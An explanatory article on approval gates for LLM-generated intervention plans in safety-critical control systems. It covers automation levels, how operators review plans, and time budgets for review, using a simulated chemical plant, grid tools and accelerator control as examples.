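# Human approval between plan and execution in safety-critical automated control

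## What is an approval gate, and where does it sit in an automated control system?

An approval gate is a point at which an automated control system has a planned response to a problem but must wait for a person to agree before it acts. That person is the operator, whoever is on duty with authority over the plant, power grid, vehicle or medical device. The operator approves or refuses an intervention plan, which is a proposed set of actions to correct or prevent an abnormal condition. Cockpit designers were already debating such gates around 1990. The debate has since widened because large language models can read alarms and write the kinds of recovery plans that people used to write themselves.

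### The layers of an automated plant

Most of what an automated plant does never passes through an approval gate. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant whose control layers are easy to tell apart. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column then separates the acetone from the unreacted isopropanol.

Regulatory control is the lowest layer. Eight controllers each keep one quantity, such as a temperature or a liquid level, at a target called the setpoint by adjusting a valve, a heater or a flow once a minute. These adjustments run without human approval because an operator could not review 480 requests an hour.

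The protective system sits at the top. It is independent equipment that shuts a process down when it reaches a safety limit. The simulated plant has eleven interlocks, each monitoring one variable. When the variable crosses its threshold, the interlock acts without human approval. It forces valves, heaters and feeds into preset positions, and six of the eleven also stop the plant. The interlocks respond to the physical state of the process, not to the instruments the regulatory controllers read, so a faulty pressure sensor can make a controller act wrongly without disabling the protection.

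Supervisory decisions, such as changing a setpoint, cutting the feed, starting a spare pump or venting gas from the reactor, sit between regulatory control and the protective system. Regulatory control can't make these decisions because it only keeps the process near its existing targets, and the protective system can only force equipment into preset positions. In most plants, operators make them by reading the alarms, working out the likely cause and acting before an interlock does. An approval gate belongs in this middle layer. It becomes an option once software takes over choosing the supervisory action and a person keeps the power to release it.

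A command passes through the layers in a fixed order: the regulatory request, any supervisory change, the protective overrides, and finally the equipment itself, which may be broken. Approval therefore does not guarantee that a command will take effect. An interlock can override an approved command, and an approved order to open a jammed valve does nothing.

The layering also limits the harm a bad review can do. If the operator refuses a good plan or takes too long to review it, the protective system will normally stop the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz assume that shutting down and restarting costs $20,000, which is much less serious than an accident. This protection depends on having a safe stopped state, which an aircraft in flight does not have.

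### From a failed pump to a plan

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling. Vapour rises through a stack of trays, a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, and a pump returns part of that liquid (the reflux) to flow down over the trays. In the simulated plant, this pump is P-201A, and its spare, P-201B, is idle.

If P-201A fails, the top of the column gets hotter and the product less pure. The temperature controller raises its demand for reflux, but no pump is running to deliver it. The trays lose liquid, and unless a person or an automatic system starts the spare pump, an interlock stops the plant about seven minutes after the failure.

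The response has six steps: detect, diagnose, plan, review, execute and verify. In OperAItor, a statistical monitor compares 42 measurements and controller outputs with their normal pattern and confirms a fault after three abnormal samples in a row. A diagnosis module ranks the possible causes. A language model then writes a plan of at most three commands and justifies it. In this case, the plan should be a single command to start P-201B.

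Before any real review, software checks that the plan is executable, meaning that the equipment exists and the numbers fall within permitted ranges. A plan can pass this check and still make the shutdown happen sooner.

The approval gate sits at the next step, review. Vyas and Mercangöz use automated validators here, software that checks a plan by rules, by simulation or with a second model, and they don't test a human reviewer. A person could also review the plan, either alone or after the software. If the plan passes, the system sends the command. The verification step then checks whether reflux has returned and the column is recovering, which can't be established from the command log alone.

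### Four ways to handle the same plan

Suppose the plan to start the spare pump is right. An advice-only system displays the recommendation but does not carry it out. An operator who agrees has to start P-201B by hand, and one who only partly agrees can do something else, such as cutting the feed first.

With an approval gate, the start command is already prepared, and the operator's approval releases it unchanged. Not having to enter the command saves the operator effort and prevents entry mistakes, but it also removes a chance to reconsider.

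With a veto window, the operator has to act to stop an action rather than to approve it. The screen shows that the spare pump will start in, say, sixty seconds, and it starts unless the operator cancels. Under direct execution, the system starts the pump at once and the operator learns about it from a message.

If the operator is attentive and agrees, all four end with the same pump running, at somewhat different times. If the operator doesn't respond because they are away from the desk, busy with another alarm or unsure, the spare stays idle under advice only and under a gate, but starts under a veto window.

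These distinctions go back to Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people might control remote underwater vehicles used for searching, manipulating and recovering objects, and how the degree of automation affects that control. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation to counter the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or it wasn't.

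In the wording that became standard in 2000, the scale has ten steps. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The steps that matter here are in the middle:

- Level 4: the computer suggests one course of action.
- Level 5: it carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
- Level 6: it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
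- Level 7: it acts, then informs the human.

The approval gate (level 5) and the veto window (level 6) are next to each other on this scale, which can obscure how different they are. If the operator doesn't respond, the system holds the action at level 5 but carries it out at level 6. A higher number doesn't mean a better design. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to.

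A single scale also combines functions that a designer can automate to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided automation into four classes of function, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing an action. In the pump example, software gathers the measurements, analyses them and selects the plan, and the gate holds back only the action.

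How well an operator can check a plan at an approval gate depends on what else the operator can see. Two control rooms might have the same gate, but in one the operator sees the raw trends in flow and temperature as well as the software's diagnosis, and in the other only the diagnosis. The second operator has little to test the plan against except the reasoning that produced it.

Aviation researchers distinguish management by consent from management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation operates on its own but needs explicit approval before certain steps. The Airbus A320, for example, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the job requires unless the human objects.

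The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, introduced in 1990, largely took the second approach. When a component fails, the aircraft usually reconfigures the affected system before alerting the pilots. But Douglas did not fully automate any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight, so the cockpit uses both approaches. A plant could likewise start spare pumps directly but put an approval gate before venting gas.

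| Arrangement | What starts the spare pump | If the operator does not respond | Level | Aviation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The operator, by hand | The spare stays idle | 4 | None in common use |
| Approval gate | The system, once the operator approves | The spare stays idle | 5 | Management by consent |
| Veto window | The system, when the delay runs out | The spare starts late | 6 | Management by exception |
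| Direct execution | The system, at once | The spare is already running | 7 or higher | Management by exception, if the operator can still override |

### Approving a plan and watching one run

Writers on AI often use looser terms, describing the human as in, on or out of the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines all three. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without approval, and this requirement is an approval gate. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person receives status updates and gives guidance. With a human out of the loop, the system acts by itself, perhaps after some initial instructions.

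They consider the first arrangement suited to discrete actions with long periods between decisions, such as planning a trajectory, and the second to cases where people may decide too slowly. The failed pump fits neither description well, because starting a spare is a very discrete action but the operator has only minutes to decide.

Approving an action at a gate is a different job from watching a system that acts on its own. At a gate, the operator judges a forecast of whether starting the spare pump will help. Someone watching a system that has already acted can see whether the reflux came back, which is better evidence, but it arrives after the plant has changed. If the action was wrong, rejecting it is no longer enough. The operator has to notice the error, work out a correction for the new state of the plant and carry it out. For a pump, that may only mean switching it off again, but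 gas vented from a reactor cannot be put back.

The two jobs also fail in different ways. If an inattentive approver never answers, the original fault continues. If an inattentive watcher misses a wrong action, or an approver clicks yes without reading, the wrong action keeps running. So an experiment on how well people monitor running automation can't simply replace one on how well they screen plans.

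Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that talk of loops blurs this kind of difference. They would ask a designer, among other things, whether the machine acts unless halted or needs a positive instruction. Their title refers to using "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe when nobody has shown that the human has any effect. The complaint seems fair, and it applies equally to approval gates, because a gate guarantees that someone agreed but not that they checked.

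### What a gate might gain and what it might cost

The most natural argument for a gate is that the operator may know something relevant that the software doesn't. *Automation* (1997), a National Research Council chapter on air traffic control, points out that no automation or designer can foresee every possibility in a complex environment, so the operator's experience and judgement will be needed for the rest. For example, the operator may know that a fitter took P-201B apart this morning and that the database still lists it as available. The argument only works if the operator has such knowledge and has time to recall it.

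A second argument concerns responsibility. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility but very little to do. If operators must answer for what the plant does, it seems reasonable to let them decide on its actions before it takes them.

But requiring human approval can also misplace responsibility. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. Green was writing about public administration, but a plant owner could similarly blame the operator who approved the plan.

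The gate might also catch a wrong diagnosis, and there is at least some evidence that wrong diagnoses occur. When OperAItor's monitor first confirmed a fault, its rule-based diagnosis ranked a true cause first in 14 of 20 scenarios. Two language models, both small by the standards of late 2026, did so in 15 and 18. All three methods ranked a true cause in the top three every time, so a reviewer who sees the whole list would have a true cause in view. Experiments on consent are needed to show whether operators make use of it.

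However, an approval gate adds delay. The fault continues while the operator reads the plan, and the plan can go stale, meaning that the conditions it assumed no longer hold by the time someone approves it. Vyas and Mercangöz froze the simulated plant while their software computed a response, so their results do not include the effects of this delay.

Reviewing a plan also adds to the operator's work. One broken pump can set off several alarms, so a request for approval will tend to arrive when the operator already has the most to read.

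The most serious objection is that the human check may be weak. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, together with passive monitoring. On this view, the person at the gate is already outside the control loop.

Bainbridge (1983) noted the related irony that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but still expect them to take over in abnormal conditions. An approval gate creates a smaller version of this problem. The software diagnoses and plans, presumably because it is faster or better at it, and a person who now gets less practice at either has to judge the result.

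A review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, supports this, though only by analogy. Combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was already better than the human and improved it where the AI wasn't. The review was not about approval gates in plants, but if the same pattern held there, a gate would help while the planning software is mediocre and start to do harm once the software plans better than the person reviewing it.

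## How is a plan reviewed before it is executed?

A review begins when the software finishes a plan and ends when someone can see whether the plan worked. The system freezes the plan and displays it with its evidence, the operator checks it and decides whether to approve it, and the system checks the plant again before sending any command. Even an operator with excellent judgement can approve a bad action if the display hides the relevant reading or the plant changes shortly after they approve.

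### Freezing the plan and showing the evidence

The system first has to lock the plan's contents. If the planning software can still revise a number while the operator reads, the plant may receive a different plan from the one the operator approved. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a lock in a physics laboratory where a language model writes code to control trapped ions, which are charged atoms that electric fields hold in place. Approval there is a digital token that is valid only for a request with exactly the approved contents.

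The operator needs to see what they are approving. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans missions for a swarm of drones and gives the operator three views of each plan: a short summary in ordinary language, the model's reasoning on request, and the code the drones will run. The summary is the quickest to read, but only the code determines what the drones do, so an operator who reads the summary alone is trusting that the two match. The approved code goes straight to the drones, which stops the model from changing the plan after approval. Ji and colleagues argue that this removes the risk of model errors during execution, but the drones will still run any error the operator missed.

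The display should also separate measurements from guesses. In OperAItor's stricter checking configurations, Vyas and Mercangöz keep a trusted log of measurements, alarms and pump states, and they treat the language model's diagnosis as a hypothesis that cannot count as evidence for an action. They wrote the rule for software, but a human reviewer needs the same separation. The statement "Reflux pump failed" deserves more trust if it comes from the pump's status signal than if the model inferred it from a warm column.

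### What the operator checks

The reviewer first checks whether the suspected fault explains the alarms and whether anything contradicts it. OperAItor's diagnosing model has to list the evidence for and against each candidate fault, along with checks an operator could make to tell the candidates apart. This format seems useful to a reviewer because most of the wrong first guesses in the simulated plant involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted gas vent and a faulty pressure sensor.

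A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice in industry, describes a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a heat-producing reactor and then recommends a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or exceeds its authority. A model with an incomplete diagnosis can also be right to recommend holding, verifying or escalating.

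The operator has to check that each action pushes the plant the right way. In one simulated fault, for example, the reflux drum, the tank that supplies the reflux pump, was leaking, and an agent working without a validator lowered the drum's target level. The controller then drew out even more liquid, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began. With no agent, it would have lasted about 36 minutes.

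Side effects are harder to see because they appear elsewhere in the plant. An action that clears the alarm on the screen may drain a tank two units downstream. If the control room has a simulator, it can help the operator find these effects. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that ranks possible changes to a power grid and lets the operator try one in a power-flow simulation before choosing.

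Preconditions are the facts that must hold for the action to work. For example, the spare pump must be available and its valves must be open. For a setpoint change, Vyas and Mercangöz require checks that the controller is in automatic mode and that its measurement is sound. For opening the valve that vents the reactor, they require a recovery plan and evidence about the pressure.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026), a classification of the actions that AI agents take, ties an action's reversibility to the recovery mechanisms that the agent's deployer actually provides. An action that someone can later compensate for may still hurt people first. An operator should therefore ask who would undo the action, with what equipment and how soon.

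Finally, the operator reviews the fallback, which covers what they will do if the action fails and what the plant will do if they refuse it. An operator who doesn't know what the plant will do without the action has little to compare the plan with.

The operator can then approve, edit, reject or defer the plan. The software should repeat its checks on an edited plan, since operators can mistype numbers. A rejection is most useful when the operator gives a reason. In the drone system, the operator's objection, such as a gust of wind that the model doesn't include, becomes a high-priority constraint on the next plan. OperAItor similarly returns a validator's objections to the planning model and allows at most four proposals per decision.

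Deferring can mean requiring more evidence, escalating or pausing. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) provides for all three, as well as allowing, monitoring and denying. It treats undoing an action as a separate operation, because refusing a proposal prevents an effect, while undoing acts on one that has already happened. Operators could confuse the two if a control room puts both behind a single "reject" button.

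### How experienced operators judge an option

Few operators would work through those checks one at a time. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied power-plant operators in the 1970s, drew the steps of a full control decision as a ladder. On the way up, the operator notices that something is wrong, gathers observations and identifies the state of the plant. At the top, they consider how that state affects their goals, such as safety and production. On the way down, they choose a task, plan a procedure and carry it out.

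Rasmussen's main point was that a novice may need the whole ladder, but an experienced operator often takes a shortcut, recognising a pattern in the readings and going straight to a familiar task. In the failed pump example, the operator sees a stopped motor and a warming column and immediately decides to start the spare.

An approval gate brings the operator in late, after the software has assumed what state the system is in and a procedure has been written. To check the procedure properly, the operator has to go back to the observations and ask whether they support that assumption. The gate itself does not ensure that anyone does this.

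Gary Klein, an American psychologist, reached a similar view of expertise in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders about difficult incidents. The commanders recognised the type of situation they faced, so they knew what to expect next, which cues mattered, what they could achieve and what usually worked. They rarely compared options side by side. If they had doubts about an action, they imagined it playing out in that building, and if they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or moved on to another. Klein called these recognition-primed decisions.

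Researchers have applied the same ideas to power grids. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) reviews control-room practice and naturalistic decision making, the research tradition that Klein helped found. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) cites an earlier model in which grid operators mentally simulate control actions to anticipate their effects.

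In Klein's account, a commander who makes a plan gets both the action and the expectations from recognizing the situation. A reviewer, however, sees the proposed action first and may then interpret the situation to fit it.

Checking a displayed plan is easier in one respect, because the operator no longer has to remember that P-201B exists. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) draws on Donald Norman's observation that a shopping list turns recall into recognition, and a displayed plan does the same for the operator. But trying to remember might also have brought to mind an alternative that the software left out. Having operators look at the trends and form their own expectation before they open the plan could plausibly help, though only experiments with displays can show whether it does.

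### GridOptions: choosing among familiar plans

Recognition works best on plans that the operator has seen before, and GridOptions, a tool in daily use, was designed with this in mind. It helps operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, prevent congestion (overloaded lines). It proposes changes to how lines connect inside substations, which redirect power using existing equipment.

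*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version limited to a part of the grid with nine controllable substations. A strategy specifies how those substations are configured at every time step of the following day. The software screens the possible configurations, builds strategies that trade off line loading against the amount of switching, and narrows them to about 20 to 30 for a given day.

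They decided that even this was too much, because a fresh set of strategies each day could overload the operators, who would have to understand every unfamiliar one thoroughly before using it. The first deployment therefore uses a fixed shortlist, which the team updates perhaps once a month after going through new strategies with the operators. Much of the review happens in advance, without time pressure, and on the day the operator mostly has to judge whether a known strategy fits. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) similarly calls it impractical for an operator to choose among thousands of configurations in real time.

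Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded three operators using GridOptions and mapped their work as 20 steps. The operators first chose the day and the data. They then examined the default strategy to find which hours had overloads, which lines were affected and how badly. They brought up the software's alternatives only after that, and inspected them in the same way. Finally, they opened a substation drawing to see the exact switches. This order seems sensible because the operator understands the problem before seeing any proposed solution.

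The operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew the switching actions, an example of Rasmussen's shortcut in a real control room. Skipping them is presumably harmless when the strategy is what it appears to be, but the drawing is also where an operator would notice a wrong switch in a plan that looks familiar.

GridOptions only provides advice, so the switching is up to the operator. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis project with TenneT, Koster (2025) still described that advice as going one way, from the tool to the operator.

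Of the designs discussed here, GridOptions has the best evidence about human reviewers, though that evidence is limited. All eight senior operators who used the tool took part in the study, and each completed 11 small tasks, some with help. The three who filled in the usability and workload questionnaires found the tool easy to use. But Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test never included a case where the tool offered a less than ideal solution. The study therefore did not test whether an operator's review would catch a bad plan.

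### Approving the whole plan or each step

An operator who approves a whole plan of several commands can see how the steps fit together and only has to answer once. Approving each step separately gives the operator fresh readings before every answer, but means more interruptions. It can also be dangerous, because refusing a later step can leave the plant halfway through a procedure that is safe only if completed, for example with the feed cut and the heating still on.

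The weakness of whole-plan approval is that the reviewer cannot know what will happen between steps. The first command may fail and the second still run as if it had succeeded. A colleague may operate the same equipment from another panel, or an interlock may trip. Later steps may also depend on measurements not yet taken. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in their automatic checks, which follow only one path through each script because they simulate it with one assumed result per measurement. Ten yes-or-no measurements could lead to 1,024 paths. A human reviewing a branching plan also has trouble covering every path, probably with far fewer than ten measurements.

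*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework that combines the two kinds of approval. It runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. A language model turns an operator's request into a complete plan before any tool runs. In planning mode the operator sees all the steps and can approve, edit or reject each one.

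Osprey can pause again just before anything takes effect so that a person can inspect and change the generated code. Read-only analysis can run without approval, but at the accelerator every step that controls the machine needs a person's explicit consent. Users can turn on plan review with a typed command and adjust the approval settings while the system is running. How strict the approval process is therefore depends on local policy and on whoever last changed the settings.

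In the demonstration, someone asked for a script to move a set of magnetic devices from their widest gap to their narrowest and back while measuring the size of the beam. The request specified 30 points, a five-second wait after each move and five measurements at five per second. If the sweep takes 30 points in each direction, each device makes 60 moves in about six minutes. Hellert and colleagues write that the sequence ran without operator steering, so approval of the script seems to have covered all those moves.

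That may be fine for a slow, bounded scan on a healthy machine. But in a plant with a developing fault, the column lasts only slightly more than six minutes without its pump. A reasonable compromise is to approve the whole plan but add conditions between the steps. Execution then continues only if the last action had its expected effect, and stops for a second approval before anything irreversible.

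Hellert and colleagues built human review into Osprey but did not measure it. They do not report how many plans operators changed or refused, or any test with a faulty plan.

### When nobody answers

An approval gate holds the action until the operator responds, so the system needs a rule for what to do if the operator doesn't respond. It can keep the request open, cancel it at a deadline, pass it to another person or fall back on an action that someone authorised earlier.

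The trapped-ion laboratory blocks every request until either the software or a person approves it. Most requests need only the software's approval. It runs each script in a simulation, compares every hardware operation with limits that the operator has set for each device, and approves the script if everything falls within them. A person reviews sensitive operations, mainly those that could damage hardware irreversibly, and cases where the automatic review can't produce a result, such as when the simulation computer is unreachable.

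The agent cannot operate some equipment. The software refuses any script that operates the oxygen doser, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. For permitted operations, an operator can issue a token that allows a set number of repeated uses, so one approval can cover a routine series. The automatic review checks only hardware limits, not whether the experiment makes sense.

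As with Osprey, the laboratory has built a human review but has not measured how well operators judge the requests that reach them. Wang and colleagues set out to test the agent and the software filter instead.

Blocking by default suits a laboratory because an experiment that doesn't run usually does no harm, but inaction has consequences for a column without reflux. When OperAItor runs out of acceptable proposals, most of its configurations send no new command, while the regulatory controllers and interlocks keep operating. With the failed pump, this leads to a shutdown within minutes, so choosing "no action" as the timeout rule in effect means choosing the shutdown. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the automation of software security, makes the general point that people can't approve each action when there is less time to decide than a competent person needs for the review.

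When no proposal is predicted to restore normal operation, one of OperAItor's configurations can send the best partial remedy if that remedy does better in simulation than no action. A human gate could apply the same rule when a request goes unanswered, but the remedy would then go ahead unless someone vetoed it, so the gate's owners should probably call it a veto window for that action.

### Checking again after approval

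An operator approves a plan based on the state of the plant at the time of review, so the approval may no longer be valid if conditions change. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) gives the example of a delivery network in which vehicles need fresh authorisation to enter a region that has reopened after a closure, because earlier approvals do not carry over.

Software can enforce this by storing a fingerprint of the system's state with each approval and refusing to act if the state has changed, as Fatmi (2026) proposes in *Faramesh*. Applied literally, this rule would block every action in a chemical plant, where readings change constantly, so the designers have to choose which changes matter. A one-degree rise at the top of the column shouldn't cancel the approval for the pump, but a tripped interlock should.

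The rules, like the plant, can change after a plan is approved. In the trapped-ion system, automatic approvals don't expire. If an operator tightens a device's limits, a script that passed under the old ones can still run until the operator cancels its stored approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accept this because simulating every script again after each change would be too burdensome during routine tuning.

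The gap is longer for GridOptions, which works from forecasts made the evening before. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues leave checking its strategies against real-time data for future work. Osprey can pause for an approval and resume exactly where it stopped, but it restores only the state of the software, so the resumed plan may be wrong if the accelerator has changed in the meantime.

### A review record for the failed pump

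The record below shows a complete review in the pump example. The failure and shutdown times come from the simulated plant, and the two-minute detection time comes from a separate test of the same fault. The operator and the remaining times are invented for illustration.

| Time after failure | Stage | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Event | P-201A stops. A top-priority alarm sounds. |
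| 2:00 | Detection | The monitor confirms a fault. |
| 2:10 | Frozen plan | Version 1, one command: start P-201B. Forecast without action: shutdown at 6:54. |
| 2:10 | Evidence | Measured: P-201A stopped, column top warming, reflux demand high. Inferred: the pump has failed and the drum is sound. |
| 2:15 | Diagnosis | The pump's status signal agrees with the temperature trend. The drum level shows no sign of a leak. |
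| 2:25 | Direction and side effects | Starting the spare restores reflux. The controller is already demanding a high flow, so watch for the drum emptying too fast. |
| 2:35 | Preconditions | P-201B available, valves open, no maintenance tag. |
| 2:45 | Reversibility and fallback | The operator can stop P-201B at once. If flow does not return, cut the feed and prepare a controlled stop. |
| 3:00 | Decision | Approved by the shift operator. Valid until 4:00, and only while P-201A is stopped, P-201B is available and no interlock has tripped. |
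| 3:01 | Recheck | All conditions still hold. |
| 3:02 | Execution | Start command sent. |
| 5:00 | Verification | Reflux flowing, liquid returning to the trays, top temperature falling. Drum level steady. |

The conditions attached to the approval matter most when something unexpected happens. If a second operator starts P-201B by hand at 2:58, the recheck has to detect that the spare is already running and cancel the command. If the first operator hasn't answered by 4:00, the request expires and goes to the shift supervisor, who has less than three minutes left before the interlock acts.

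If the operator knows that P-201B is disassembled, they reject the plan and give that as the reason, and the planner must then work without the spare. It might propose cutting the feed, and the operator would have to judge whether that gives them useful time or only makes the shutdown gentler.

Verification can also fail after a review that seemed perfect. P-201B may show as running while a closed valve keeps the reflux from reaching the column. The operator could then tell only from the flow and the tray levels that the fallback is needed.

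## How much time does review add, and when is the delay harmful?

Review has to fit between the start of a fault and the point at which a correction would no longer help. In that time, the system also has to detect the fault, the software has to write a plan, and the action has to take effect, so the operator gets only the time those steps leave. That can be more than an hour when a fault develops slowly, and a few minutes of review then make almost no difference, but a fast fault can leave less time than the operator needs to read the screen.

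### The time budget for the failed pump

If nobody acts after the reflux pump fails, the simulated plant stops after 6.9 minutes, or 414 seconds. In a separate test of the same fault by Vyas and Mercangöz, the monitor took 120 seconds to confirm it. One of their setups, a small language model whose plans go through rule-based checks, averaged 28 seconds per decision. Suppose also that the spare pump needs 60 seconds after starting to bring enough liquid back to the trays (this figure is an assumption). The time left for review is then

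414 − 120 − 28 − 60 = 206 seconds.

The plan reaches the operator 2 minutes 28 seconds after the failure, and approval after 5 minutes 54 seconds is too late to save the run. The plant was paused in Vyas and Mercangöz's trials, so the trials did not test this time limit.

Review latency is the time from presenting the plan to receiving the operator's decision. It has four parts: noticing, understanding, deciding and commanding. Noticing lasts until the operator turns to the request, including any wait behind other requests. Understanding means reading the plan and comparing it with the alarms and trends. Deciding may be quick if the readings agree, but if the operator has to phone the workshop to ask whether anyone has taken the spare pump apart, the call could use up all 206 seconds. Commanding means pressing the button and completing any confirmation step.

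Designers can easily shorten the wrong part of the review. A one-click approval button saves a few seconds when the operator enters the command, but that step was probably already the shortest. A distinct sound for approval requests helps operators notice them sooner, and a clearer display of the evidence helps operators understand it faster.

### How often would the review be late?

An average review time doesn't answer this, because a plant stops on the slow reviews. Human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people fail at safety tasks, uses a time-reliability model for the purpose. A common version assumes that response times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve:

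P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

Here t is the time left for review, m is the median review time, and σ measures how widely the times spread around the median. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The lognormal shape suits response times because they can't fall below zero but can run very long. A review might take half the usual time if it goes well, or five times the usual time if the reviewer is confused. In the 1980s the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) timed crews on power-plant simulators and fitted curves of this kind to the results.

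Take a median of 90 seconds and a spread of 0.8 for the pump. Both values are assumptions, since nobody has timed operators on this task. They imply that about two-thirds of reviews take between 40 and 200 seconds. The calculation is then

ln(206/90) = 0.83, and 0.83/0.8 = 1.04, so P(late) = 1 − Φ(1.04) ≈ 0.15.

So about 15% of reviews would come too late, even though the typical one finishes with almost two minutes to spare. The late share would be about 6% with a median of 60 seconds and 25% with a median of 120 seconds. Consistency matters about as much as speed. If the median stayed at 90 seconds but the spread fell to 0.4, only 2% would be late. Practising on the same few plans might reduce the spread, which is another argument for the fixed shortlist that the Dutch grid operators use.

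The result also depends heavily on which pump fails. The simulated plant has four other pumps with spares, and Vyas and Mercangöz report trip times for three of them. The table uses the same 208 seconds of detection, planning and action for each, although Vyas and Mercangöz measured detection time only for the reflux pump.

| Failed pump | Plant stops after | Left for review | Late if the median review takes 90 seconds | Late if it takes 5 minutes |
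|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 6.9 min | 3.4 min | 15% | 68% |
| Distillate (top product) | 12.4 min | 8.9 min | 1% | 23% |
| Bottoms (liquid from the column's base) | 38.7 min | 35.2 min | Under 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Feed | 71.1 min | 67.6 min | Under 0.01% | Under 0.1% |

The right command (start the spare) and the display are nearly the same in every row, but a five-minute review would usually lose the plant in the top row and almost never in the bottom two. A plant-wide rule that operators must approve every spare-pump start would therefore be harmful for the pump in the top row, though harmless for those in the bottom two.

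The very small numbers in the table deserve little trust. The formula assumes that the operator always answers eventually, but some requests go to an empty desk or an operator who never hears the alert. If that happens with probability q, the chance of a late review becomes

q + (1 − q) × P(late).

When q is 2%, the bottoms pump's risk is also 2%, almost all of it from requests that nobody answers. Allowing more time doesn't help with those requests, but a rule that passes them to a second person would. For the reflux pump, a q of 2% raises the risk only from 15% to about 17%.

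In the model, slow reviews also occur at random. In practice, they are probably the hard cases, where the evidence conflicts or the plan looks odd, so a deadline would cut off review where it is most useful. An operator who can see the deadline may also hurry. Hurrying lowers the share of late reviews but may increase the share of wrong ones, which the formula doesn't count.

### Finding more time without rushing the operator

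Time can also be saved before the plan reaches the operator. In the budget above, statistical detection takes 120 of the 414 seconds, but the plant has a top-priority alarm for a failed pump. One of Vyas and Mercangöz's two decision schedules let an active alarm trigger the planning software, while the other waited for the statistical monitor. If planning starts as soon as the pump fails, the operator gets 326 seconds instead of 206, and the share of late reviews drops from 15% to about 5%.

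Automated checks take up some of the same limited time. With the same small model, checking each plan in a simulation of the plant raised the average decision time to 118 seconds. That would leave the operator only 116 seconds, and more than a third of the reviews would be late. With two slower models, simulation-checked decisions averaged 336 and 405 seconds, so if detection took two minutes, the plant would have stopped before the plan appeared. Late 2026 hardware and models can be faster, but a designer who wants both a simulation and a human review still has to allow time for both.

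Faults that develop slowly are often slow to detect. When the reactor's hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, the monitor took 8.5 minutes to detect the problem, which is longer than the column can run after its reflux pump fails. The delay hardly mattered because the plant would have run for nearly 168 minutes without intervention.

### What nuclear and process engineers assume

Safety engineers have long avoided relying on quick human responses. German nuclear engineers, for instance, design automatic protection so that no operator has to act during the first 30 minutes of an accident. In the United States, an industry standard sets minimum times that must pass before a safety analysis may count on an operator's action. In chemical plants, a common rule of thumb is that an operator's response to an alarm counts as a layer of protection only if the operator has at least about ten minutes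 to respond. Even then, analysts usually assume that the response fails about one time in ten.

These are cautious conventions, not measurements of how fast people respond. A trained crew can often act within a minute or two, but the half-hour rule is meant to ensure that the plant survives if they don't.

A nuclear plant typically validates a response time by running several crews through the accident on a full-scale simulator and checking that even the slower ones finish with time to spare. For work outside the control room, staff walk to the equipment and go through the steps against a stopwatch. A known weakness of both methods is that people in a test expect something to happen, so they may notice it sooner than a crew eight hours into a quiet night shift would.

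The conventions also concern people following a written procedure for a known accident, which is a different task from reviewing a plan that software has just written. Review could be quicker, because the diagnosis and the command are already on the screen, or slower, because the operator has to find out whether they are right. Anyone who wants to rely on a gate would have to time it in the same way, with real operators, some bad plans and no warning.

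### A veto window in a nuclear reactor

A veto window is an alternative when there isn't enough time to wait for approval. For decades, boiling-water reactors have used one for a drastic action.

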